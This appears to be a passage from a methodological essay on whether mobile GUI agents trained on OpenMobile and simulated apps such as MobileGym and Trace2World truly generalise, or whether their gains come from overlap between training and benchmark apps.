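*OpenMobile* comes close to this for its instructions. The paper prints the 116 pairs and the full prompts, and its project page lets anyone browse the trajectories. Yan and colleagues do better on apps because they give a complete list for the emulator, but they report only summary figures for similarity and no count of trajectories per app.

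Developers who build on other people's data need to pass along information about overlap. The Hugging Face dataset card *GUI-Owl AndroidWorld SFT Mix* describes a training mixture of 450,000 steps, about 37% of them from OpenMobile. Any model trained on this mixture will have been trained in AndroidWorld's apps, even if its developers have never run the benchmark. According to the card, the mixture "accepts in-domain overlap by design". A company that keeps its training tasks secret could still publish a similar statement and a list of the apps used in training.

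## Covering the test's functions: general skill or fitting the benchmark

*OpenMobile* collected all its training data in AndroidWorld's 20 apps, and agents trained on that data did much better on AndroidWorld. The paper argues that they improved because the training covered a broad range of app functions, not because they overfitted the benchmark. One experiment removed the training tasks most similar to the test tasks and repeated the training. The paper's evidence makes it unlikely that the agents relied on near-copies of test tasks, but it is much weaker on whether they would have improved as much in other apps.

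### From random taps to training tasks

The developers used Gemini-3.1-Pro to describe the elements on each distinct screen in the map that random exploration had produced. The model labelled an element "functionality" if the app provides it, such as a button or switch, and "data" if a user created it, such as a calendar event. Each description had to make sense without the screenshot. For a Wi-Fi switch, it should include where the switch is in the settings menus and what it does to the phone.

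Gemini wrote new tasks from one screen on the map, one screen that leads directly to it, and up to three that directly follow it. It also received descriptions of 30 related functions from elsewhere in the same app, which a program chose by cosine similarity, skipping near-duplicates. A task could therefore combine functions that no single random exploration had reached together. Gemini was prompted to write tasks with several steps and to include functions in obscure parts of the app. It did not receive AndroidWorld's test instructions.

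A language model scored the tasks for complexity, clarity and reasonableness. The developers dropped unclear or unreasonable tasks, removed near-duplicates and capped the number of tasks per app, which left about 2,800. To record demonstrations, they had a weaker model start each task and a stronger one take over when a monitor detected a mistake. This produced about 34,000 steps, an average of 12.2 per task.

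### The case against overfitting

By the developers' measure, only 3.5% of the training tasks closely resemble a test task. When they removed the 10% of training tasks most similar to the test, success on AndroidWorld fell only slightly. Removing the most similar 40% lowered it notably more than removing a random 40%.

The cut removed 10% of the 2,800 tasks, or 280, almost three times the number with a similarity above 0.7. If the developers ranked tasks by the same score, they removed the nearest neighbour of every test task that had one above 0.7. An agent that depended on those close matches should have become much worse. But the score misses some matches, so a few near-copies, such as the task of recording a short video, may well have survived.

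The developers explain the larger drop at 40% by saying that the most similar tasks include the apps' core functions. Without those tasks, the agent can't acquire essential skills. To support this, they measured functionality coverage, the share of the elementary functions required by the test that also occur in the training tasks. If F_test and F_train are the two sets of functions, then

functionality coverage = |F_test ∩ F_train| / |F_test|

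A language model broke each test task into its functions. Scheduling a team meeting for 10am tomorrow, for example, requires the agent to create an event and set its title, date and start time. If the training tasks included all of these functions except setting a start time, coverage of this task would be 75%.

Coverage rose steadily as the developers added training tasks. It was consistently higher than in a comparison set for which Gemini received only the screens from one exploration run, not the whole map. The trained agent succeeded more often on tasks with higher coverage and less often on tasks that needed many functions. The developers conclude that broad coverage drives performance, and their project page also credits an improvement in "generalizable agentic capability".

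The comparison set gives only modest support for this. With 1,500 trajectories from each set, the agent trained on tasks from the whole map completed 48.3% of AndroidWorld, and the agent trained on the comparison set completed 45.3%. Scores varied by a few points between runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Human judges also rated the whole-map tasks as more complex in 26% of pairs and less complex in 12%, so the two sets differed in more than coverage.

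### What removing similar tasks can separate

| If the agent mainly learned | Removing the closest 10% should | Removing the closest 40% should |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of test tasks | Cost a lot | Cost a lot |
| The functions used in the test | Cost little, since other tasks use them too | Cost more than random removal |
| Skills that any phone task teaches | Cost little | Cost about as much as random removal |

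The results fit the middle row best. They count against both simple copying and the idea that any varied practice on a phone would have worked as well. Some of the gain evidently depends on practising what the test covers.

The experiment can't show whether those functions would be useful in another app. An agent might learn how to create an event in any calendar, or it might learn where Simple Calendar Pro puts the button and the date field. Removing the calendar tasks would take away either kind of knowledge. Even after the 40% cut, the agent can still learn the menus of AndroidWorld's apps from the roughly 1,700 tasks that remain in those apps.

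The random comparison also doesn't control for how much the agent practises in each app. Close matches are concentrated in the calendar, the to-do list and the recipe app, so removing the most similar tasks probably removes far more practice in those apps than random removal does. The agent may do worse because it has spent less time in them, regardless of which functions the removed tasks covered. A fairer control would remove as many tasks from each app as the similarity-based removal did, but choose them at random within the app. If performance fell as much as it did after removing the similar tasks, the loss would be due to less practice in particular apps.

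### Why coverage doesn't settle the question

An agent trained on AndroidWorld's 116 test tasks would have 100% functionality coverage, so high coverage doesn't rule out even the most blatant contamination. Coverage also doesn't measure breadth in the ordinary sense. Adding thousands of tasks in banking and travel apps would make the training much broader, but might not change its coverage of AndroidWorld at all.

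App-level overlap would also produce a link between coverage and success. An agent trained on most of the functions a task needs had probably also seen most of the screens. Knowing those screens would raise its success rate even if that knowledge were useless in other apps. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Tran and colleagues found that success was about 11 points lower when agents did the same task in a new app, although they didn't know which apps most of their agents had trained in.

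Differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern even if training had no effect. Creating an item and giving it a title are common operations, so they are likely to appear in generated tasks, and most models can already do them. An obscure export option is less likely to appear and harder to find. Tasks with high coverage might therefore have been easier before training. The developers partly address this by grouping tasks by the number of functions they need, but two tasks that each need four functions can differ greatly in difficulty. A better test would compare coverage with the improvement over the starting model on each task, because that removes the easy tasks' initial advantage.

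Coverage would be better evidence of general skill if it were broken down by the app in which the agent practised each function. For example, a test task that creates a note in Markor could count as covered in Markor, covered only in Joplin (the other note-taking app), or not covered. If practice in Joplin helped almost as much as practice in Markor, the agent would have learned something about notes in general. *OpenMobile*'s published tasks and trajectories should make this analysis possible, at least for functions that several of the 20 apps share.

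Another of the developers' experiments is better evidence of general skill. They trained agents on 1,500 trajectories in the same apps but varied how they recorded them:

| Source of the demonstrations | Recoveries from mistakes per trajectory | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker model's own successes | 0.10 | 33.8% |
| The stronger model alone | 0.42 | 44.8% |
| The stronger model taking over after mistakes | 1.56 | 48.3% |

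Every agent trained in AndroidWorld's apps, so access to those apps can't explain the differences between them. The ability to notice and correct mistakes seems likely to help in any app. But the 3.5-point lead over the stronger model alone is small, and better demonstrations may also teach an agent more about the specific app. Testing these agents in other apps would show whether general skill or familiarity with the benchmark's apps matters more.

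### Transfer to AndroidLab and MobileWorld

The developers also tested their final agents on two benchmarks that had not supplied any training data.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 25.5% | 51.7% | 26.2 | 103% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidLab | 10.6% | 22.7% | 12.1 | 114% | 2.5 |
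| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MobileWorld | 7.7% | 14.8% | 7.1 | 92% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld | 47.6% | 64.7% | 17.1 | 36% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidLab | 43.5% | 51.5% | 8.0 | 18% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MobileWorld | 9.4% | 17.7% | 8.3 | 88% | 2.1 |

Both models gained at least twice as many points on AndroidWorld as on either of the other benchmarks. One would expect this if part of the AndroidWorld gain came from knowing its apps. But the starting scores differ widely, and the comparison changes when the gains are measured on a different scale.

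The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 50% has odds of 1 and a rate of 75% has odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before. If training doubles the odds, an agent that starts at 50% reaches 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 points. An agent that starts at 10% reaches 18.2%, a gain of 8.2 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's gains on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld are close to these, so measured by the odds ratio, it improved about equally on both.

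The relative gains suggest transfer even more strongly. Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 36% on AndroidWorld and 88% on MobileWorld, although it gained fewer points on MobileWorld. The developers cite a relative improvement of over 50% on MobileWorld as evidence of generalisation. The figure is correct, but a large relative gain is easy to achieve from a low starting score.

No scale is correct for every purpose. Percentage points suit a user who wants to know how many more tasks the agent will finish. Odds ratios account for the difference between a ten-point gain from 10% and one from 50%, but they assume that training shifts the odds by a similar factor on hard and easy benchmarks. If many MobileWorld tasks are beyond a small model whatever its training, even the odds ratio could understate the transfer. A result that holds on only one scale is therefore weak evidence about inflation.

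For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain is larger on AndroidWorld than on AndroidLab in both points and odds ratios, but the difference in odds ratios could easily be due to chance. If each task were attempted once and outcomes were independent, the 95% intervals for the odds ratios would be about 1.8 to 5.4 for AndroidWorld and 1.3 to 4.9 for AndroidLab. The developers averaged three runs, which should narrow the intervals somewhat but still leave them overlapping.

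Qwen3-VL-8B's apparent shortfall on AndroidLab may be an artefact of its starting score of 43.5%. The developers took some starting scores from other groups and give no variation between runs for this one, so it may come from a different set-up. Xiao and colleagues, testing UI-Mem, reported 34.8% for the same starting model on AndroidLab. With that figure, the gain would be 16.7 points and the odds ratio 2.0, almost exactly the same as on AndroidWorld.

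### How new the other apps are

The developers describe these results as transfer to unseen apps, but four of AndroidLab's nine apps have a namesake or near-equivalent in AndroidWorld. Xu and colleagues also chose apps for AndroidLab that work without an internet connection or an account, much as AndroidWorld's designers did, so even the unfamiliar apps are similar. Separate results for the five apps without a counterpart would be more informative than the overall gain.

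MobileWorld is probably the better test of how agents handle new apps. According to *MobileWorld* (2025), 41 of its 201 tasks use the social network Mastodon and 18 use the workplace chat app Mattermost, neither of which is in AndroidWorld. Some tasks use several apps, so between 20% and 29% of tasks use at least one of the two. Another 30 tasks use a calendar. The agents attempted only the 117 screen-only tasks, and the share that use new apps may differ among those.

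Other agents built on Qwen2.5-VL make the picture less clear. UI-Venus-7B and ScaleCUA-7B started from the same model but trained on different data.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenMobile*, 7B | 51.7% | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 49.1% | 41.3% | 8.5% |
| ScaleCUA-7B | 27.2% | 30.0% | 7.7% |

OpenMobile's agent leads ScaleCUA by 24.5 points on AndroidWorld but trails it by 7.3 on AndroidLab. If the AndroidWorld lead came mostly from general skill, we would expect the agent to have at least a small lead on AndroidLab. But it is also ahead on MobileWorld, which knowledge of AndroidWorld's apps alone would not easily explain. The other agents may have trained in apps more like AndroidLab's, in which case familiarity could be affecting both comparisons.

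Yan and colleagues later tested the 8B agent in simulated commercial apps, where it completed 13.7% of the tasks in one benchmark and 13.5% in another. They give no scores for Qwen3-VL-8B before training, so although the agent still struggled in such apps, we can't tell how much it had improved.

*MobileForge* reports a similar transfer test with clearer labels. It calls AndroidWorld "in-domain" because its training tasks came from that benchmark's apps, and it calls MobileWorld "out-of-domain". The table shows the number of tasks completed, out of 116 on AndroidWorld and 117 on MobileWorld.

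| Starting model | Generated training tasks | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 47 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 200 | 55 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 900 | 59 | 12 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0 | 65 | 44 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 200 | 75 | 46 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 900 | 78 | 48 |

GUI-Owl is the more useful case because its starting score on MobileWorld is not close to zero. After training on 900 tasks, it solved 13 more tasks on AndroidWorld and four more on MobileWorld, with odds ratios of 1.6 and 1.2. Here the gain was smaller outside the training apps on both scales, though the four extra tasks could be luck.

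With 900 training tasks instead of 200, each model completed three or four more tasks on AndroidWorld. On MobileWorld, one model completed three fewer and the other completed two more. More practice in the same apps had no clear benefit elsewhere, although the changes are too small to rule one out.

### The missing experiment

A larger version of the two-copy comparison between Google Clock and Clock You would settle the dispute. One copy of a model would train in AndroidWorld's apps and the other in different apps of the same kinds, with equal amounts of data covering the same functions. The two copies should do about equally well on AndroidWorld if only function coverage matters, but the first copy should do better if knowledge of the apps matters too.

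The experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of new screens from that of new functions. It increased the number of training apps from 15 to 53 while keeping the amount of data fixed. But every training set included the same 15 apps, and the added apps probably brought new functions. The experiment shows that a greater variety of training apps helps in unseen apps, but not whether the new screens or the new functions were responsible.

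AnyAppBench would be a practical starting point, because researchers could use its templates to give both copies the same tasks and the same number of demonstrations. The final test would have to use only AndroidWorld tasks in the 11 apps the two benchmarks share. It should also include a third group of apps that neither copy has used, because one set of demonstrations might be better than the other.

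Training two more copies without the functions that the test requires would separate the effect of functions from the effect of apps. Suppose the starting model completes 45% of the tasks and the four copies then get these invented scores:

| Where the copy trained | Test's functions included | Test's functions left out |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's apps | 65% | 56% |
| Other apps | 58% | 49% |

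In this example, practising the test's functions adds 9 points and practising in the test's apps adds 7. The removal experiment resembles a comparison within the top row, because it removes functions from training but keeps the apps. The dispute is about the left column, where the best copy would lose 7 of the 20 points it gained if it had learned the same functions in other apps.

With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the difference between two copies would have a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the effect in the example. The experiment would need several attempts per task and preferably several training runs for each copy.

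## Training in simulated copies of apps

To compare two sets of training apps, researchers need apps that a program can reset and in which it can score the agent's work. Most popular apps don't allow this. A shopping app, for example, keeps its orders on the company's servers, where researchers can't read or undo them, and an agent's mistake may cost real money. Some developers therefore build simulated copies of such apps and train agents in them.

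Training in a copy of the Chinese shopping app Taobao gives an agent practice with a kind of app that AndroidWorld lacks. If the test also uses Taobao, or someone else's copy of it, the agent has also been practicing for the test.

### What a simulator makes possible

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated phone that runs in a web browser. It has 12 everyday apps, including Reddit, WeChat and Spotify, and 16 system apps. The simulator stores everything an agent can change as structured text. Loading a saved text resets the phone, and comparing the texts from before and after an attempt shows whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything else. Group Relative Policy Optimization needs several attempts from the same starting point, which the simulator can provide by loading one saved text into many browsers.

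Each simulated phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in about three seconds. When Wu and colleagues measured AndroidWorld's emulator, it used 4.5 GB and took 78 seconds to start. They ran 256 simulated phones on one server and finished their 256-task test in about six minutes.

The agent sees only screenshots, so a copy has to show the right screen after each action but doesn't need the real app's servers. MobileGym leaves out live recommendations, fraud checks and network delays, along with each app's less common features.

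### Building a copy

For OpenMobile-2, Yan and colleagues added simulated copies of 35 commercial apps to the 28 apps in MobileGym and called the result MobileGym++. They specified each app's data and interactions before drawing any screens. For an "Add to cart" button, for example, they specified that a tap adds the item to the cart, and included a check that the item and quantity match. People then compared each copy with the live app and corrected the differences. Automatic checks then confirmed that every specified interaction had working code and that the main workflows changed the app's data as intended.

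*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to turn recordings of real apps into working copies. People recorded 1,570 successful tasks in 50 apps. Each recording shows only one path through an app, so the models had to infer the rest. For example, two home screens, one showing Xi'an and the other Beijing, could be separate pages or one page with a different city selected. The method settles such questions before any code is written, and leaves out behaviour that the recordings can't explain. It then replays every recorded task in the copy and repairs the code where the result differs from the recording.

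A simulated copy can reach the same final state as the real app through different steps. In Meituan, a delivery app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation before anything changes. Wang and colleagues also built a copy in the style of PhoneWorld, another simulator project, and in that copy the first tap turned quick pay off. A checker that tested only the final setting accepted this result. An agent trained in that copy could learn to stop before confirming the change in the real app.

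Such errors make a large difference to training. Wang and colleagues trained agents in two sets of copies, one checked against the recordings and the other checked only with tests derived from the copy's own design. They then ran 100 matched tasks in the simulator and on real phones:

| How the copies were checked | Gain in the simulator | Gain on real phones |
|---|---|---|
| Against the recordings | 16.7 points | 15.7 points |
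| Against their own design | 17.7 points | 9.7 points |

The agent trained on the less accurate copies gained slightly more in the simulator but much less on the phone. A developer who looked only at simulator scores would therefore have picked the worse copies. The gains are averages over three training runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

### A simulated shopping app and the real one

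One of Yan and colleagues' tasks is to buy a particular insulated flask in their copy of Taobao, have it sent to the saved address marked "School" and pay in instalments. Suppose an agent practises such purchases in the copy and then takes its test in the real app. Training and test could have four things in common:

| What they could share | In the copy | In the real app |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colours, icons and the position of the cart button | Nearly the same, plus adverts and pop-ups |
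| Workflow | Search, choose a version, add to cart, pick an address, pay | The same, if the copy is accurate |
| Data | Invented products, prices and addresses | Different products, prices and addresses |
| Checker | A program that looks for a paid order with the right details | A person or a model that judges the screens |

Testing the agent on the real app changes the data and the checker but keeps the workflow and most of the appearance. The test therefore shows whether the agent memorised the simulated copy's products or learned to satisfy its checker, but not whether the agent could use another shopping app.

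Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on MobileGym's 160 training templates and tested it on 256 others in the same 28 apps. Its success rate rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. They also ran 59 of the test tasks on a real phone, where contacts, places and other details differed. The agent completed 19 of them before training and 43 afterwards, a gain of 40.7 percentage points, compared with 42.8 for the same tasks in the simulator.

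The researchers chose the 59 tasks by their simulator results, leaving out nearly all the tasks that both versions of the agent usually failed there. Both versions also failed all 15 of those tasks that they tried on the phone. The 40.7-point gain is therefore far larger than the gain on the full test would be. If the other tasks showed no gain, the 24 extra successes would raise the score on all 256 tasks by about 9 points. Still, nearly all of the simulated gain on the 59 tasks remained when the data changed, so memorised data can't have been its main source.

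What an agent learns in a simulated copy of an app still applies in the original. This helps developers train agents cheaply, but they should count the copy as the same app when they report overlap. Developers sometimes describe success in the original as generalisation. The agent has generalised from simulator to phone, but not to a new app.

The same applies to two copies of one app. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) describes a test with 557 tasks in 17 simulated apps. MobileGym++ also simulates eight of those apps, including JD, WeChat and Spotify. A ninth, Booking.com, was among the real apps on Yan and colleagues' emulator. An agent trained in one team's copy of JD and tested in another's would encounter new code and new products for sale, but both copies imitate the same shop.

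A shared checker can raise scores even when the apps differ. In MobileGym, an agent answers a question by filling in a form in an app called Answer Sheet. MobileGym++ includes that app, so its agents can practise with the form before taking MobileGym's test. Learning to fill it in correctly raises the score but is useless on a real phone, which has no such form.

### OpenMobile-2's results

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 11,643 recorded attempts, about a third of them from the simulator and the rest from Android emulators. They then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 512 tasks, using only the simulator. The table gives success rates in percent.

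| Test | 9B: start | 9B: fine-tuned | 9B: after RL | 27B: start | 27B: fine-tuned | 27B: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 9.4 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| MobileGym++ Bench, screen only | 9.3 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| AndroidWorld | 54.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 67.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| MobileWorld, screen only | 12.8 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 35.9 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| SPA-Bench, real phones | 25.5 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 31.9 | 57.4 | 59.6 |

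Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added 2.4 and 2.8 points on MobileGym, whose 28 apps are all in the training simulator, but had little effect on most other tests. Yan and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how closely the test resembles the training environment.

The results fit that explanation, but the gains are too small to establish it. They amount to six of MobileGym's 256 tasks for one model and seven for the other. The reward may also have limited transfer. It doubled when a successful agent had called a function that the simulated apps expose directly, such as a product search, instead of only tapping and typing. AndroidWorld has no such functions.

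The models also gained surprisingly little from so much practice. Each training step used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 150 steps involved 76,800 attempts, or about 150 per task. Either the models had already learned most of what they could from these tasks during fine-tuning, or they were learning things that don't help with new tasks.

### Running the test during training

Yan and colleagues ran the official MobileGym test before reinforcement learning began and again after every ten steps. The risk comes from using the results to decide when to stop training or which version to publish. Running the test doesn't itself change the model, and a developer may only want to see whether training is working. Training ended after 150 of a possible 300 steps, and they give no rule for when to stop or which version to publish.

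By step 150 there were 15 trained versions to choose from. Suppose all 15 are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation σ. The best of the 15 scores will then be, on average,

expected best score = true success rate + 1.74σ

When Wu and colleagues ran open models on this test repeatedly, the standard deviation was between 0.6 and 2.4 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, picking the version with the best score adds 2.6 points by luck, which is about the size of the reported gains. Nothing shows that the published models were picked this way, and if they are the last versions, this bias doesn't exist.

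Retesting the chosen version would remove the lucky part of its score, but the choice might still favour a version that happens to suit those 256 tasks. Choosing with separate tasks and running the official test once at the end is safer. Wang and colleagues say they used none of their benchmark's tasks to select a version.

### What the SPA-Bench result means

On real phones, the full training recipe raised the larger model's success rate from 31.9% to 59.6%. All the SPA-Bench scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 47, which suggests that the model went from completing 15 tasks to completing 28. An improvement this large is unlikely to be luck, even with so few tasks. Reinforcement learning accounts for one of the 13 extra tasks.

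On real phones, the agent couldn't rely on the simulator's data, answer form or checker. But the result doesn't show that the simulator was responsible, because two thirds of the recorded attempts came from emulators, and Yan and colleagues report no SPA-Bench score for a model trained without the simulator.

It is also unclear whether the result shows transfer to unseen apps. Yan and colleagues count 58 commercial apps in SPA-Bench. Their training environments include copies of Reddit, X, Spotify, Weibo and Taobao, real versions of eBay, Booking.com and Bilibili, and the clock, settings, files and browser apps found on any phone. Both collections are meant to cover everyday apps, so some overlap is very likely. Yan and colleagues don't say which SPA-Bench apps the agent had trained in, and their claim is about real devices, not new apps.

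A modest overlap between the apps used in training and testing could account for much of the model's gain. The evaluation used SPA-Bench's hardest level, Level 3, but the paper doesn't specify whether the tasks were the English or the Chinese ones. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), which presents a training method for GUI agents, reports that the English half of Level 3 has 50 single-app tasks in 36 apps. At that average, nine or ten familiar apps would contain about 13 tasks, as many as the model gained. A list of the 47 tasks, with the app and result for each, would show how much of the gain came from apps that were new to the model.

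### Screens from a generative model

*AppDeltaWorld* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes a screenshot of an app and an action, and generates the screen that should follow, without building a copy of the app. The system looks up which kinds of screen have followed similar actions in that app, retrieves the page structure of the best match, and has a model write the new page as web code. An image generator fills in the pictures. Most of the system's training data came from recordings of Chinese apps.

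Simulating apps with generated pages could cover far more apps than hand-built simulators, but errors build up over long tasks. The agent often got stuck in loops, and the pages got worse with each step. Only about a tenth of the generated data passed the quality checks.

The accepted data made up 28% of the training set for an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The rest came from two public sources, one of them OpenMobile, whose demonstrations take place in AndroidWorld's apps. The agent's success rate rose from 10.2% to 14.1% on MobileGym and from 9.4% to 14.9% on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks.

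Neither test shows what the generated screens contributed, because Xu and colleagues didn't test an agent there that had only the public data. They did so on AndroidLens, which compares an agent's actions with recorded ones. The measure here is how far the agent gets through a task when it receives only the overall goal:

| Training data | Average progress |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.3% |
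| Generated screens only | 22.2% |
| Public data only | 28.2% |
| Both | 33.1% |

Generated screens helped only when combined with real ones. The agent trained on both also had more data in total than the agent trained only on public data, which may explain some of its lead.

Xu and colleagues also used the system for reinforcement learning on AndroidLens's own instructions, without the recorded answers. For each instruction, the agent proposed eight actions and the system generated the eight resulting screens. An action earned a reward if its screen belonged to the largest group of similar screens. The method needs no real app, but the agent is trained and tested on the same task instances. Any improvement would therefore show how well the agent adapts to known tasks, and its score shouldn't be compared with those of agents that had never seen the instructions.

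### More training apps, or training closer to the test

The argument for simulators is that they let agents practise in kinds of app they otherwise rarely train in. Yan and colleagues' emulator had one shopping app and no social apps, while their simulator has eight shopping apps and six social apps. Their experiment with 15 to 53 training apps suggests that such variety helps agents in unseen apps, though all the training apps were on the emulator.

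*Trace2World* offers more direct evidence, because Wang and colleagues kept ten of their 50 apps out of the agent's training. The gains were:

| Where the agent was tested | Apps used in training | Apps kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 21.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Real phones | 16.3 points | Not tested |

The tasks in the two simulator groups differ in difficulty, but one subset allows a fairer comparison. The agent's score rose from 40.2% to 62.4% on new workflows in the training apps, and from 39.2% to 52.8% in the ten unseen apps. Because the starting scores are almost equal, the difference between the gains, about 8.6 points, estimates the inflation from testing in the training apps. Roughly three fifths of the gain carried over to the unseen apps. With only ten unseen apps, the inflation estimate could easily be off by ten points. The unseen apps were also built by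 the same process as the training apps, which probably makes transfer to them somewhat easier than transfer to apps built by someone else.

The same agent improved on four outside benchmarks, though by very different amounts. Yan and colleagues started their smaller agent from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, which allows a rough comparison on three of the four:

| Test | *Trace2World* agent | OpenMobile-2, 9B |
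|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 57.8% to 63.2% | 54.3% to 74.0% |
| MobileWorld, screen only | 18.5% to 27.4% | 12.8% to 38.5% |
| MobileGym | 9.0% to 25.2% | 9.4% to 38.3% |

OpenMobile-2's training environments included every app in AndroidWorld and MobileGym, and its agent gained 14.3 points more than the *Trace2World* agent on AndroidWorld and 12.7 more on MobileGym. Training in the tested apps could explain the larger gains, but so could the training method. OpenMobile-2's agent learned by imitating Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger model, while the *Trace2World* agent learned from its own attempts.

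The *Trace2World* agent gained 16.2 points on MobileGym, three times its gain on AndroidWorld, and the odds ratio was also larger (3.4 against 1.3). MobileGym resembles the training environment more closely because it is also a browser-based simulator of everyday apps. But the smaller gain on AndroidWorld is good evidence that practice in simulated apps can also help on an ordinary emulator, and AndroidWorld's small open-source apps are probably quite unlike most of the 50 apps used in training.

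Simulators thus seem to teach skills that carry over to other apps and to raise scores further on tests that resemble them. MobileGym++ is well suited to measuring these two effects separately, because its 35 new apps are distinct from the 28 in MobileGym's test. In a version of the two-copy comparison proposed for Google Clock and Clock You, one agent would train in the new apps and the other in MobileGym's own, and both would take MobileGym's test. Both agents would need the same practice with the answer form, or the difference in their scores would partly reflect how well each had learned to fill it in.
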